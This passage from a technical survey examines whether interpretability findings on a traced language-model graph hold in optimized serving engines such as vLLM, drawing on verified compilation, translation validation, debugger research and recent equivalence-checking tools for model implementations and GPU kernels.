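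The largest gap for interpretability is that B contains no internal values. CompCert's register allocation stage shows how much freedom this gives the compiler. The program entering this stage can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers to hold them. The proof requires a temporary and its register to hold the same value only while the temporary is live, meaning that the program may still read its current value. Leroy notes that requiring this at all times would stop two temporaries from sharing a register. The same stage also deletes any calculation whose result is never read.

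The theorem also assumes that the compiled program is deterministic. The easiest proof is usually that every behavior of the source is also a behavior of the compiled program. But users need the reverse, that the compiled program does nothing the source wouldn't do. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) explains that the reverse follows only if the compiled program is deterministic. If it could behave in two ways, the easier proof would show only that one of them matches the source. A serving engine that picks kernels according to load seems nondeterministic, unless the theorem treats the load as an input.

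### Checking one compilation at a time

A proof that a compiler is correct holds for only one version of it. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) argues that this tends to freeze the compiler's design, because even a small change means redoing the proof. That would be a serious obstacle for an engine that changes as often as vLLM. The paper proposes checking each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. An analyzer compares the source with the compiled program and produces either a proof that they match or an example on which they differ. A much simpler program then checks the proof.

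They tried this on a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. Their example program reads a number and counts down from it. The output N goes 3, 2, 1, and a local variable ZN holds the previous value of N. The C version updates its variables one at a time, so the two programs can't match at every moment. At one designated point in the C loop, the pair (N, ZN) takes the values (3, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 2), as in the source. But when the loop starts its second pass, N and ZN are both 3. A hook there would record a state that never occurs in the source program, even though the compilation is correct.

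*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the technique to GCC while it compiled large programs, including the Linux kernel. Two runs count as equivalent if they make the same sequence of function calls and returns, with the same arguments, return values and memory contents. Checking made compilation take four times as long. For some optimizations, the validator also raised false alarms in about 10 percent of functions because it couldn't prove that some correct changes were correct.

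Alive2 instead risks missing errors because its developers wanted no false alarms. It checks optimizations in LLVM, a compiler framework that many programming languages share, but it checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions and can miss errors that appear later. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that running the tool on LLVM's own tests led to 47 bug reports. The tool compares return values, memory and undefined behavior, but not intermediate register values. In *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models*, Wang and Xie (2024) tried it on a deep-learning chip design that they had divided into 19 modules, and it failed to process 12.

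The PyTorch compiler has no such proof, but testers hold it to a similar standard. *TorchProbe* (Su, Geng and colleagues, 2023) defines a correct PyTorch compiler as one whose compiled program gives the same output as the original program on every valid input.

### A proof with matched program points

The usual way to prove that two programs match is to pair up points in their code and state what must hold whenever both programs are there. Necula calls the resulting table a simulation relation. Take this program, which adds up multiples of 3:

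```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    t = 3 * i
    s = s + t
    i = i + 1
return s
```

Multiplication can be slower than addition, so a compiler might produce this instead:

```
s = 0
r = 0
end = 3 * n
while r < end:
    s = s + r
    r = r + 3
return s
```

The variables i and t are gone, and r does the work of both. Ignoring the possibility that the numbers grow too large for the computer's integers, this simulation relation shows that the programs match:

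| Point in the original | Point in the compiled program | What must hold there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Both have the same n |
| Top of the loop | Top of the loop | Both have the same n and s, r = 3i, end = 3n |
| Return | Return | Both have the same s |

The proof checks each way of getting from one row to another:

1. From the start to the loop, both programs set s to 0. The original sets i to 0 and the compiled program sets r to 0, so r = 3i. The compiled program also sets end to 3n.
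2. At the top of the loop, i < n exactly when 3i < 3n, so both programs continue or both stop.
3. If they continue, the original adds 3i to s and the compiled program adds r, which is the same number. Then i grows by 1 and r by 3, so r = 3i holds again.
4. If they stop, both return the same s.

By induction, the two programs return the same result for every n, including values nobody has tested.

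Suppose n is 4. Both programs add 0, 3, 6 and 9 and return 18. To find out what the third number contributes, a researcher sets t to 0 on the third pass of the original program, and the result falls from 18 to 12. In the compiled program, r holds the same 6 on the third pass, but setting it to 0 raises the result to 21, because r also counts the passes and resetting it starts the loop over.

The simulation relation explains the 21. It includes r = 3i, so setting r to 0 at the top of the loop corresponds to setting i to 0, which also makes the original return 21. The relation omits t because the original recomputes t on every pass before reading it.

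A simulation relation can therefore prove more than the theorem it supports. In Necula's definition, a relation is correct only if the programs behave the same from any pair of states that meets the conditions in one of its rows, even if no ordinary run reaches those states. If a researcher changes both programs at a matched point and the conditions still hold, the programs must behave the same from then on. For example, setting s to 100 at the start of the third pass gives 115 in both. For changes like these, the relation translates an intervention on one program into an intervention on the other, as the mapping ω does in causal abstraction.

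This has a limit, because the conditions can include facts that the compiler relied on. If a variable is always 5 at some point, a compiler may write 5 directly into the later code. The relation then needs "the variable is 5" as a condition, and if a researcher sets the variable to 7, the proof doesn't cover the resulting state. Pnueli and colleagues state such facts separately in their proof rule, as an invariant.

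Compilers don't normally output a simulation relation along with the compiled program. Necula suggests that they could, to explain to an observer how the program changed. For interpretability, this relation would be more useful than a certificate that the outputs match.

### Debuggers had the same problem

A debugger stops a program at a chosen line and displays its variables, much as a hook does for a model. In 1982, John Hennessy described what goes wrong when the program has been through an optimizing compiler. Copperman and McDowell (1992), in *A Further Note on Hennessy's "Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code"*, reproduce one of his examples:

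| Original | Optimized |
|---|---|
| F = D | D = B |
| A = B + C | A = B + C |
| D = B | F = E |
| F = E | |

Suppose that B = 5, C = 1, D = 7, E = 9 and F = 0 at the start. Both versions finish with A = 6, D = 5 and F = 9, so the optimization is correct. But suppose a programmer stops both just before the line that sets A. In the original, D and F are both 7. In the optimized version, D is already 5 because the compiler moved its assignment earlier, and F is still 0 because the compiler removed an assignment to F whose result was never used.

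Hennessy called such variables noncurrent. The debugger correctly displays what is in memory, and the mistake is to read that number as the value of F in the source code. A debugger can sometimes work out the expected value, but it can't here because the optimized program has overwritten the only copy of the 7.

Hennessy also gave algorithms for detecting noncurrent variables, and other researchers published corrections to them in 1985. Copperman and McDowell then found that newer compilers, which keep successive values of a variable in different registers, violated an assumption behind both the original and corrected algorithms. As a result, the algorithms flagged correct values as misleading, and the obvious fix made them miss some misleading values.

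Compilers produce debug information, which debuggers use to find each variable at each instruction. It is the closest thing in ordinary software to a map from the traced graph to the deployed program, and it is often wrong. Li, Ding and colleagues (2020) built a framework for testing it in *Debug Information Validation for Optimized Code*, and their project page, *Debugging Information Validation*, lists 47 bugs in GCC, 42 in LLVM and 2 in the Rust compiler. Di Luna and colleagues (2020), in *Who is Debugging the Debuggers?*, compared debugging sessions on optimized and unoptimized versions of programs and found another 34 bugs in compilers and debuggers for the same systems.

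Debug information can be wrong or incomplete even for a tiny program. Stinnett and Kell, in *Testing debug info of optimised programs*, compiled an eight-line function with light optimization. The debug information mapped 6 of the 17 machine instructions to the wrong source line, and one variable was unavailable at 4 of the 17.

A proof that the outputs match wouldn't rule out any of this, because wrong debug information doesn't change the program's results. If an interpretability tool relies on a compiler's record of where m ended up, that record must therefore be tested.

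Tice's *Non-Transparent Debugging of Optimized Code* (1999) describes ways around the problem, including limiting the optimizations, restricting what the debugger can do, and switching back to unoptimized code. Interpretability researchers have made similar compromises. Running vLLM in eager mode limits the optimizations, and a plugin that exposes only the residual stream restricts what the tool can do.

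### Making an internal value observable

The guarantee can cover an internal value if someone declares that value part of the behavior. In the countdown program, ZN is a local variable, neither an input nor an output, but Pnueli and colleagues listed it as observable, so the validator had to show that ZN matches at the designated point.

CompCert has a feature for this called an annotation. A programmer writes a special call that names a variable, and the formal semantics treats the call as an output event containing the variable's value. CompCert compiles the call to a comment in the assembly code giving the register or memory location that holds the value at that point, so the compiled program doesn't print anything. Because the event is part of the trace, the theorem guarantees that this location holds the correct value.

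Annotating a value can slow the compiled program very little. In the loop example, annotating t leaves the optimization intact, because r holds the right value at the right moment. Annotating i adds more work, because i no longer exists in the compiled program and recreating it takes an extra register and an extra addition on each pass. Annotations also restrict reordering, because a trace is a sequence and the compiled program has to reach two annotated values in the same order as the source. A GPU computes thousands of entries of m at once, so it would make sense to treat all of m as one event.

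An annotation wouldn't need m to be in memory, because it could refer to a register. In principle, a fused kernel could keep m inside the processor and convert it to 8 bits, and a proof could still show that the processor had held the right m. A hook that needs a tensor in memory can't read m in this case, but an engineer can access it by editing the kernel.

Annotations make it safe to read a value, but not to change it. In the three-line program that computes the absolute value of x as h1 + h2, a compiler may still compute y = |x| directly when h1 is annotated, as long as it also computes h1 at the annotated point. Setting h1 to zero then has no effect on y, as in the logging version from earlier. The compiled program still satisfies the theorem, because its trace contains the correct h1 and its output is correct.

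To protect the effect of a change as well, the value has to leave the program and come back. Suppose the source passes h1 to an external function and uses whatever that function returns:

```
h1 = tap(relu(x))
h2 = relu(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

In Leroy's semantics, the trace records both the arguments and the results of external calls. The value tap will return is unknown at compile time, so the compiler can't replace the sum with |x|. The program behaves normally when tap returns its input, and a researcher can set h1 to zero by making tap return 0. The theorem's single proof guarantees that y responds as it does in the source for every value tap could return.

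Tapping h1 prevents every optimization that depends on knowing where h1 came from. In the loop, a tap on t would still let the compiler replace the multiplication with an addition, but the compiler could no longer use r as both the number to add and the counter. The compiled program would need a separate variable for the number the tap returns, and setting that variable to 0 on the third pass would give the correct result, 12.

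### Which interventions a proof covers

The following account of how much either method proves about an experiment on a model's internals is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

For a verified compiler, the argument goes like this:

1. The theorem covers every source program that the compiler accepts.
2. A source program with an intervention written into it, such as a line that sets h1 to zero, is another source program.
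3. So the compiled version of the edited program behaves like the edited source.
4. The compiled version of the original program also behaves like the original source.
5. So the difference between the two compiled programs' outputs is exactly the effect that the researcher would measure in the source.

A verified compiler might turn the three-line program into |x| and the version with h1 set to zero into relu(−x). On input 3, the compiled programs would output 3 and 0, as the source programs do.

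This is a strong result, but it no longer refers to the variable. Steps 1 to 5 all hold even though the program |x| contains no h1. The compiler optimizes the original and edited programs separately, so the compiled versions may have little in common beyond the behavior the theorem guarantees. The experiment uses compiled programs to test the source computation reliably, but it doesn't show that the unedited compiled program, the one people use, has a part that plays the role of h1.

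Whether that matters depends on how the finding will be used. A company that wanted to ship a version of the model in which one entry of m is always zero would edit the source and recompile it, so it would need only steps 1 to 3. But a monitor that reads m during live requests needs m to exist in the running program, and the argument doesn't show that it does.

Step 3 also has a condition, because the theorem excludes programs that go wrong. In C, converting a floating-point number to an integer type that is too small for it is undefined. Suppose a program converts m to 8-bit integers and ordinary prompts never produce a value outside the allowed range. The unedited program is then safe, but a large steering vector could push m out of range, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about that run. Clipping the values before converting them avoids this problem.

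In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues describe translation validation as verifying an optimization for one particular input program instead of for all programs. An edited model is a different program, so it needs its own check. If each edit zeroes one entry of m in one layer, validating every such edit to the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take 458,752 checks.

The checks can run automatically, and Leroy shows that an unproved compiler counts as a verified compiler if it discards every result rejected by a validator that has been proved correct. This removes the difference between verified compilation and translation validation in principle, but the researcher still has to check each edited program and can't know in advance that it will pass.

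A better solution is to make the intervention an input. The researcher adds the permanent edit described earlier, which multiplies m by a row k, but makes k an input to the graph. The researcher then compiles and validates that graph once. A full validation covers every input, so it covers every choice of k, including all 458,752 single-entry experiments if each layer has its own row. Alive2's checks would cover them only up to its limit on loops. To set entries to values other than zero, the graph needs a second input row that it adds to the product.

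When k is an input, the compiled program responds correctly to the intervention even if m never exists in it as a separate value. To read m under the same guarantee, the researcher must make m an output too. As with permanent hooks, the proof applies to users' requests only if the company serves the version with the extra input or output.

### Proofs about rounded numbers

All the examples so far used whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, a theorem about preserving behavior first has to specify which results count as the same.

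CompCert takes the strict option. Boldo, Jourdan, Leroy and Melquiond gave it a formal semantics in which every operation follows the rounding rules of the international floating-point standard, and proved that the compiled program's results match the source program's to the last bit. The compiler may make changes that never affect the result, such as replacing x / 4 with x × 0.25, but it may not regroup a sum or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds only once.

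A strict semantics still allows fusion, because the theorem doesn't restrict where a program keeps its values, but the fused kernel can't skip any roundings. In the earlier example, fusion changed an entry of m from 200 to 201. A strict kernel could still do both steps without storing anything in between, but it would have to round after the first step and return 200. The sum of 14,336 products in Dm could also be split among several cores, as long as the source program already specified the split.

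Lopes and colleagues are also strict in Alive2, counting two floating-point results as matching only if they are equal. This rule still required them to decide how to treat NaN, the "not a number" value that results from operations like 0 / 0, because a computer can write NaN as many different bit patterns. When they wrote, LLVM's developers hadn't agreed whether a program must preserve the pattern, and either answer made some of LLVM's existing optimizations incorrect.

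Serving engines get part of their speed from changes that a strict semantics forbids. Icing, a language that Becker, Darulova, Myreen and Tatlock introduced in 2019, lets the programmer mark the parts of a program where the compiler may make such changes, using a stated list of rewrites such as regrouping a sum. The semantics allows any result that some choice of these rewrites could produce, and the proof guarantees that the compiled program returns one of those results.

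In bfloat16, 256 + 1 + 1 is 256 or 258 depending on the grouping. If the list of allowed rewrites includes regrouping, both results count as correct. The guarantee doesn't limit how far apart the allowed results can be. If the list includes merging a multiplication with a subtraction, the compiled PyTorch function that returned infinity instead of 1 would also count as correct under a proof in this style. One of Icing's optimizers can attach conditions to a rewrite, which could exclude such cases, but someone has to know which conditions to write.

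A guarantee that the value is either 256 or 258 does not help with a probe whose threshold is 257. The researcher needs a separate proof that all the allowed results fall on the same side of the threshold, or at least within the tolerance δ.

Flexible rounding also weakens the argument about edited programs. Suppose an intervention changes the last 1 in the sum to 0. The exact result falls from 258 to 257, an effect of 1. In bfloat16, the edited sum is 256 in any order, because 257 rounds to 256. The original sum may be 256 or 258, so the measured effect is either 0 or 2, and the proof allows both. With strict rounding, the source and compiled programs would at least produce the same effect.

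## Equivalence checks on real language model implementations

No published proof appears to cover a whole language model in a serving engine, from the readable source down to the kernels and their rounding. But recent tools check parts of that path. Some compare a model's Transformers and vLLM versions, and others check a single compiler rewrite or GPU kernel. Most don't account for rounding and are designed to show that outputs match, so claims about internal values need further argument.

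### Matching a Transformers graph with a vLLM graph

Emerge comes closest to comparing a traced graph with a deployed program. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built it to check whether the Transformers and vLLM versions of a model compute the same mathematical function. Emerge captures a graph of each version with Dynamo and combines the two in an e-graph, a data structure that sorts nodes into classes of equal nodes. The versions match if their output nodes end up in the same class. On part of GPT-2, it works like this:

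1. Emerge runs both versions on the same tokens, records the values they compute, and pairs up their inputs and weights. The two versions store one weight matrix with rows and columns swapped (transposed), which Emerge discovers by comparing the loaded numbers.
2. If both graphs apply the same operation to inputs that are already in the same classes, Emerge merges the results. This takes care of the embedding, addition and normalization at the start of the model.
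3. Next comes a matrix multiplication, for which Transformers uses an operation called `addmm` and vLLM one called `linear`. The operations differ but their values match, so Emerge traces both back to earlier nodes that they share and replaces those nodes with variables. The result is a candidate rule: linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c).
4. Emerge tries to validate the rule. If the rule passes, Emerge merges the two nodes and can reuse the rule in every later layer.
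5. Emerge repeats the process until the outputs share a class or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If it fails, it works backwards from the outputs to the earliest mismatch it can't explain.

If a rule's operations only rearrange tensors or do simple arithmetic, Emerge uses a solver (a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample) to check the rule for all possible values. For example, GPT-2 computes its queries, keys and values together, in this case as one row of 1,536 numbers. One version cuts the row into pieces of 512, and the other cuts it into three equal pieces. The results agree for 1,536 numbers, but a row of 2,048 would give four pieces in the first version and three in the second. The solver therefore proves the rule only for rows of 1,536 numbers.

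The solver can't analyze the inside of a fused kernel. vLLM's attention is a single operation, and Emerge has a rule that matches it to the SDPA call in Transformers plus some rearranging. Emerge tests this rule and the `linear` rule on random inputs of suitable shapes.

Emerge matched complete versions of GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi, taking from 11 seconds for a GPT-2 with 70 million parameters to 350 seconds for a Mistral with 12 billion. It used 86 rules across the five models, counting a rule once for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22 passed only random tests. None of the five results is a complete proof, because every model needs an attention rule and those rules were only tested, though Zhan and colleagues describe the outcome as full functional equivalence.

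### Bugs that change the model

To test whether Emerge finds real errors, Zhan and colleagues recreated 13 bugs that developers had already fixed in vLLM or Transformers. Emerge detected 10 and traced six of them to the exact operation. In one, the two versions of Gemma used different formulas for GELU, the activation function Gemma uses where Llama uses SiLU. The formulas differ by less than 0.001 everywhere, and Emerge by default treats values within 0.01 as matching, so it presumably caught this bug by comparing the operations' settings rather than their values.

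Emerge also found eight new issues, all of which developers confirmed. In several, one of the programs ignored an option in the model's configuration. For example, GPT-2 normally divides its attention scores by a constant (8 for heads with 64 numbers per vector) before softmax. The `scale_attn_weights` setting turns this division on or off, but the SDPA and FlashAttention backends in both Transformers and vLLM ignored it.

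Models that keep the division on aren't affected. If a model turns it off and two tokens' scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring token should get about 55 times the weight of the other. If the backend divides by 8 anyway, it gets only 1.6 times the weight. Researchers usually pick the eager backend to record attention patterns, so they would study the model as configured, while users would be running a different function with the same weights.

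Another new issue is a real case of the long-prompt scaling in the earlier graph capture example. The first version of Qwen rescales its attention when the prompt exceeds its base context window, but vLLM left this step out. The bug was present with default settings.

Emerge missed three of the 13 known bugs. Two, in Mistral and Phi-3.5, involved behavior that only long prompts trigger. The test inputs never reached the relevant branch, so the captured graph didn't contain it. The same limitation applies to mixture-of-experts models, where Emerge captures only the experts that its inputs use. The third missed bug was in the weight-loading code, which runs before the captured graph begins.

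### When a matched variable has the same effect

A successful match also maps internal variables between the two implementations, because a class with a node from each graph pairs a variable in Transformers with one in vLLM. A tool like this could help with vLLM's flat models, for which no compiler supplies a map. In a 16-bit Llama, m should have a counterpart because both versions pass it from one operation to the next. SiLU(Gx) and the attention pattern P should not have counterparts, because vLLM computes them inside fused operations, which Emerge matches only at their inputs and outputs.

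Zhan and colleagues don't test interventions, but we can work out from the algorithm when a match would guarantee that an intervention has the same effect on both programs. The earlier three-line program for the absolute value and the version that only logs h1 compute h1 in the same way, so Emerge would pair the two copies. It could also match the outputs, using the rule relu(a) + relu(−a) = |a|, which holds for every a. The programs would then count as equivalent, with h1 correctly paired. But setting h1 to 0 can change the output of only one of them, because the rule allows the output to be computed from x without using h1.

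In the GPT-2 example, the input to the matrix multiplication is the variable a in the rule. If the rule holds for every a, it also holds for one that a hook has set. An intervention on a matched variable therefore carries over if every rule that Emerge uses downstream of it treats it as a variable and not as an internal part of a pattern. Researchers can check this by reading Emerge's rules. They also have to look for duplicates, because a class can contain several nodes from one graph, and the intervention has to change them all.

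Even then, the match doesn't limit how far the activations differ numerically. After each merge, Emerge keeps one of the two values and reruns the next operations on it, so each comparison starts from identical inputs. In the real programs, small differences pass from layer to layer. The two values of m in layer 16 could therefore differ by more than 0.01 even if every individual step matched to within 0.01. Even 0.01 is a lot for some probes, since an error of that size in every entry of m could move the score of the earlier example probe by up to 1.4.

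### Models split across several GPUs

Entangle looks for a map between variables as part of the check. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Entangle*, designed it to compare a model written for one GPU with a version that spreads the work over several. It goes through the one-GPU graph operation by operation and tries to find a way to rebuild each result from tensors in the distributed version, using only rearrangement and sums across GPUs. If it can't, it reports the operation where it failed.

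Suppose two GPUs share the MLP in layer 16, and for one entry of Dm the first GPU computes 3 and the second computes 8. Entangle would record that this entry is the sum of the two parts, here 11. The researcher then knows that removing the entry means setting both parts to zero, since zeroing only the first leaves 8.

The check works on the graphs alone, without running the model. It took less than two minutes for one layer of each model tested, including Llama 3 and a vLLM version of Qwen2. Wang and colleagues used it to reproduce nine real bugs. In one, engineers at ByteDance had split both the tokens and an expert's weights between GPUs. Each GPU multiplied its share of the tokens by its share of the weights, so half of the necessary products were missing. The results still had the expected shape, so a shape check couldn't have caught the error.

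Entangle assumes that the two versions it compares contain the same fusions. Its check can therefore support applying a finding from a one-GPU version to an eight-GPU version, but not from an unfused traced graph to a fused program.

*TTrace* (2025) takes a more empirical approach. The tool runs distributed training and a trusted single-device version, then compares their intermediate tensors, including in bfloat16 and 8-bit formats. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in the training software Megatron-LM. It also found seven of the 13 bugs that Zhan and colleagues collected. Comparing tensors this way is close to a direct test of value equivalence with a tolerance, but only for the inputs tested.

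### Below the captured graph

Emerge compares two graphs from the compiler's front end. A full-precision m can disappear in the later stages, which are vLLM's fusion passes, Inductor and the final kernels. These stages also have bugs. Su and colleagues found 20 in PyTorch's compiler and in Triton, the language in which Inductor writes GPU kernels. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines Through Cross-Layer Constraints* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 36 issues in three other compilers. The paper's tool also records choices that a successful compilation doesn't reveal, such as padding a tensor dimension from 1 to 16.

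One way to gain confidence in these stages is to prove each rewrite rule correct once, for all models. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *TensorRight* for XLA, a compiler from Google. They took 175 rules from one of XLA's main optimization steps and proved 115 of them correct for tensors of any size and number of dimensions, mostly in under a second each. Their system could express only 121 of the 175 rules, so the unproved ones aren't necessarily wrong.

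Their proofs need to cover any number of dimensions because a rule can hold for lists and fail for tables. In one of their examples, one side of the rule keeps the first half of a tensor along each dimension, rounding up, and the other side keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every entry that is past the first position in all dimensions. For the list (5, 6, 7), the two sides keep (5, 6) and (5, 7), and both end up as (5, 0). For a table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), one side gives the rows (1, 2) and (4, 0), while the other gives (1, 3) and (7, 0).

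A rewrite that has been proved equivalent to the original program can still remove a variable that a researcher has studied. *Axon* (2026) describes a tool that searches for faster versions of tensor programs. One of its examples, in code that starts with RMSNorm, swaps the order of a multiplication and the matrix multiplication after it. Suppose the input is (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5, and the matrix has a single column (10, 5). The original program normalizes the input to (0.2, 1.4), then computes 0.2 × 10 + 1.4 × 5 = 9. The swapped version computes 1 × 10 + 7 × 5 = 45, then divides by 5, which also gives 9. Because the swapped version never computes the normalized input, it has no such value to pass to a probe trained on it.

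### Proofs about single kernels

Other checks work one level lower, on the GPU kernels themselves. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2025) introduced Volta, a checker that can verify matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention. Newer tools handle more of the code that serving engines run.

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) addresses timing bugs in fast kernels that ordinary tests often miss. In these kernels, some threads load the next block of a matrix while others multiply the current one. If the programmer forgets to make the kernel wait for a multiplication to finish, the kernel may read the result too early. The error depends on timing, so the kernel can pass every test and then fail on a busy server.

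For fixed tensor shapes, SentryWard checks all possible timings of a kernel and then checks that the kernel's output matches a reference. It verified 105 of 189 kernel configurations from widely used libraries and flagged 64 for possible errors. The work led to fixes in vLLM and three kernel libraries (CUTLASS, FlashInfer and FlashMLA).

Proofs like these could replace the random tests that Emerge uses for attention. They hold for all queries, keys and values, so they would also cover an intervention on any of those. They wouldn't cover an intervention on P, because SentryWard reduces a kernel to a formula for its output in terms of its inputs and eliminates the intermediate reads and writes.

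Some models run on specialized accelerators instead of GPUs. For these, *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that a compiler's operation matches the hardware commands that replace it. The method lines up the loops on both sides and describes how their data corresponds, much like a simulation relation. This description includes where the accelerator stores each part of a tensor, which a researcher would need to know to read an activation from the hardware. Users have to supply much of this description by hand, and the most complex proof, for one layer on the FlexASR accelerator, involves 29 loops.

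### What tolerances hide and real numbers miss

Most of these proofs treat a model's values as real numbers, without rounding, mainly because solvers take much longer to check floating-point arithmetic. *Axon*'s solver took 0.15 seconds to check the RMSNorm swap with real numbers and 248 seconds with floating-point numbers. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which models the rounding in three generations of GPU matrix hardware, also notes that solvers have historically scaled poorly on floating-point problems.

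If a check ignores rounding, any difference it finds must be a mistake in the mathematics. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) uses this to search for bugs in production libraries. It runs a kernel and a trusted reference on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then checks whether the two formulas are equal. Among 2,408 kernels from 41 code repositories, it found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown.

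They estimate that an ideal version of ordinary testing could have caught only 47 of these bugs. Six of the bugs caused errors smaller than the tolerance a correct kernel needs for rounding. One of the six is in a normalization kernel from the FlagGems library. The kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant, and later recovers v from r. The correct formula is v = 1/r² − ε, but the code adds ε, so it gets v + 2ε.

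If ε is 0.00001 and v is 1, the code gets 1.00002, which looks like a rounding error. But if v is also 0.00001, the code gets 0.00003, three times the correct value. Because the relative error depends on the input, passing a tolerance check on typical prompts doesn't guarantee passing it on unusual ones. An intervention that makes an activation nearly constant shrinks its variance, so it could reveal a bug that doesn't show up in ordinary runs.

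Other bugs on the list would invalidate an interpretability finding. In the library attorch, an attention kernel used head 0 for every head, so all the heads gave the same output. A researcher might find in eager mode that head 5 tracks the subject of a sentence, but no head would do this in a program that used this kernel.

A proof over real numbers doesn't account for rounding. It would hold for both of the bfloat16 kernels from the earlier example, even though they return 256 and 258 for the same sum.

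### Sampling the programs that actually run

The alternative is to run both programs and count how often they disagree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, turn such counts into a statistical guarantee. They choose a distribution of inputs and define p as the probability that the original and compiled models predict different labels for a random input. If p is greater than some threshold θ, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is less than

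(1 − θ)ⁿ.

If two models disagree on 1 percent of inputs, 100 random samples will still show no disagreement 37 percent of the time, so 100 successful tests are weak evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error, takes 2,995 samples without a disagreement. ProCerDCL evaluates the evidence repeatedly as samples come in, corrects for the repeated evaluations, and stops once the answer is clear. In 840 checks of models compiled with Inductor or NVIDIA's TensorRT, it accepted that the rate was at most 0.1 percent in 817 cases, rejected this in 4 and reached no conclusion in 19. Each check covered small random changes to one input, so an acceptance applies only to inputs close to that one.

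Unlike most of the proofs, this method includes every compiler stage and all the rounding, because it uses the programs' actual results:

| Tool | What it compares | What it covers | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerge | Transformers and vLLM graphs | All values for solved rules, random samples for the rest | Real in proofs, floating-point in tests |
| Entangle | One-GPU and distributed graphs | All values, if both graphs have the same fusions | Algebraic rules that ignore rounding |
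| TTrace | Intermediate tensors in training | The runs it records | Floating-point |
| TensorRight | Two sides of a rewrite rule | Tensors of any size | Ignores rounding |
| SentryWard | A GPU kernel and a reference | All values and timings, for fixed shapes | Real |
| Racer | A GPU kernel and a reference | All values, for a given launch configuration | Real |
| Bolt, from Gaonkar and colleagues | An operation and accelerator commands | All values, for fixed sizes | Real in its main example |
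| ProCerDCL | Predictions before and after compilation | A chosen distribution of inputs, with a stated risk of error | Floating-point |

ProCerDCL's guarantee covers predictions, but the method works with any yes-or-no test, so a researcher could apply it to interventions. Each sample would pair a random dangerous prompt with a random entry of m to set to zero. The researcher would run the traced graph and the deployed program, each with and without the intervention, and count a disagreement if zeroing the entry stops a refusal in only one of them. With four runs per sample, 2,995 samples would take 11,980 runs. The deployed program would need a way to zero the entry, such as the permanent row of ones that multiplies m.

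Li and colleagues assume that the result for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch, which isn't true of an ordinary serving engine. The researcher could use a batch-invariant mode if the deployed engine does too. Otherwise, each sample should also include a server load drawn at random from the service's actual loads. The bound would then hold for typical traffic, but not against an attacker who searches for prompts on which the two programs disagree.
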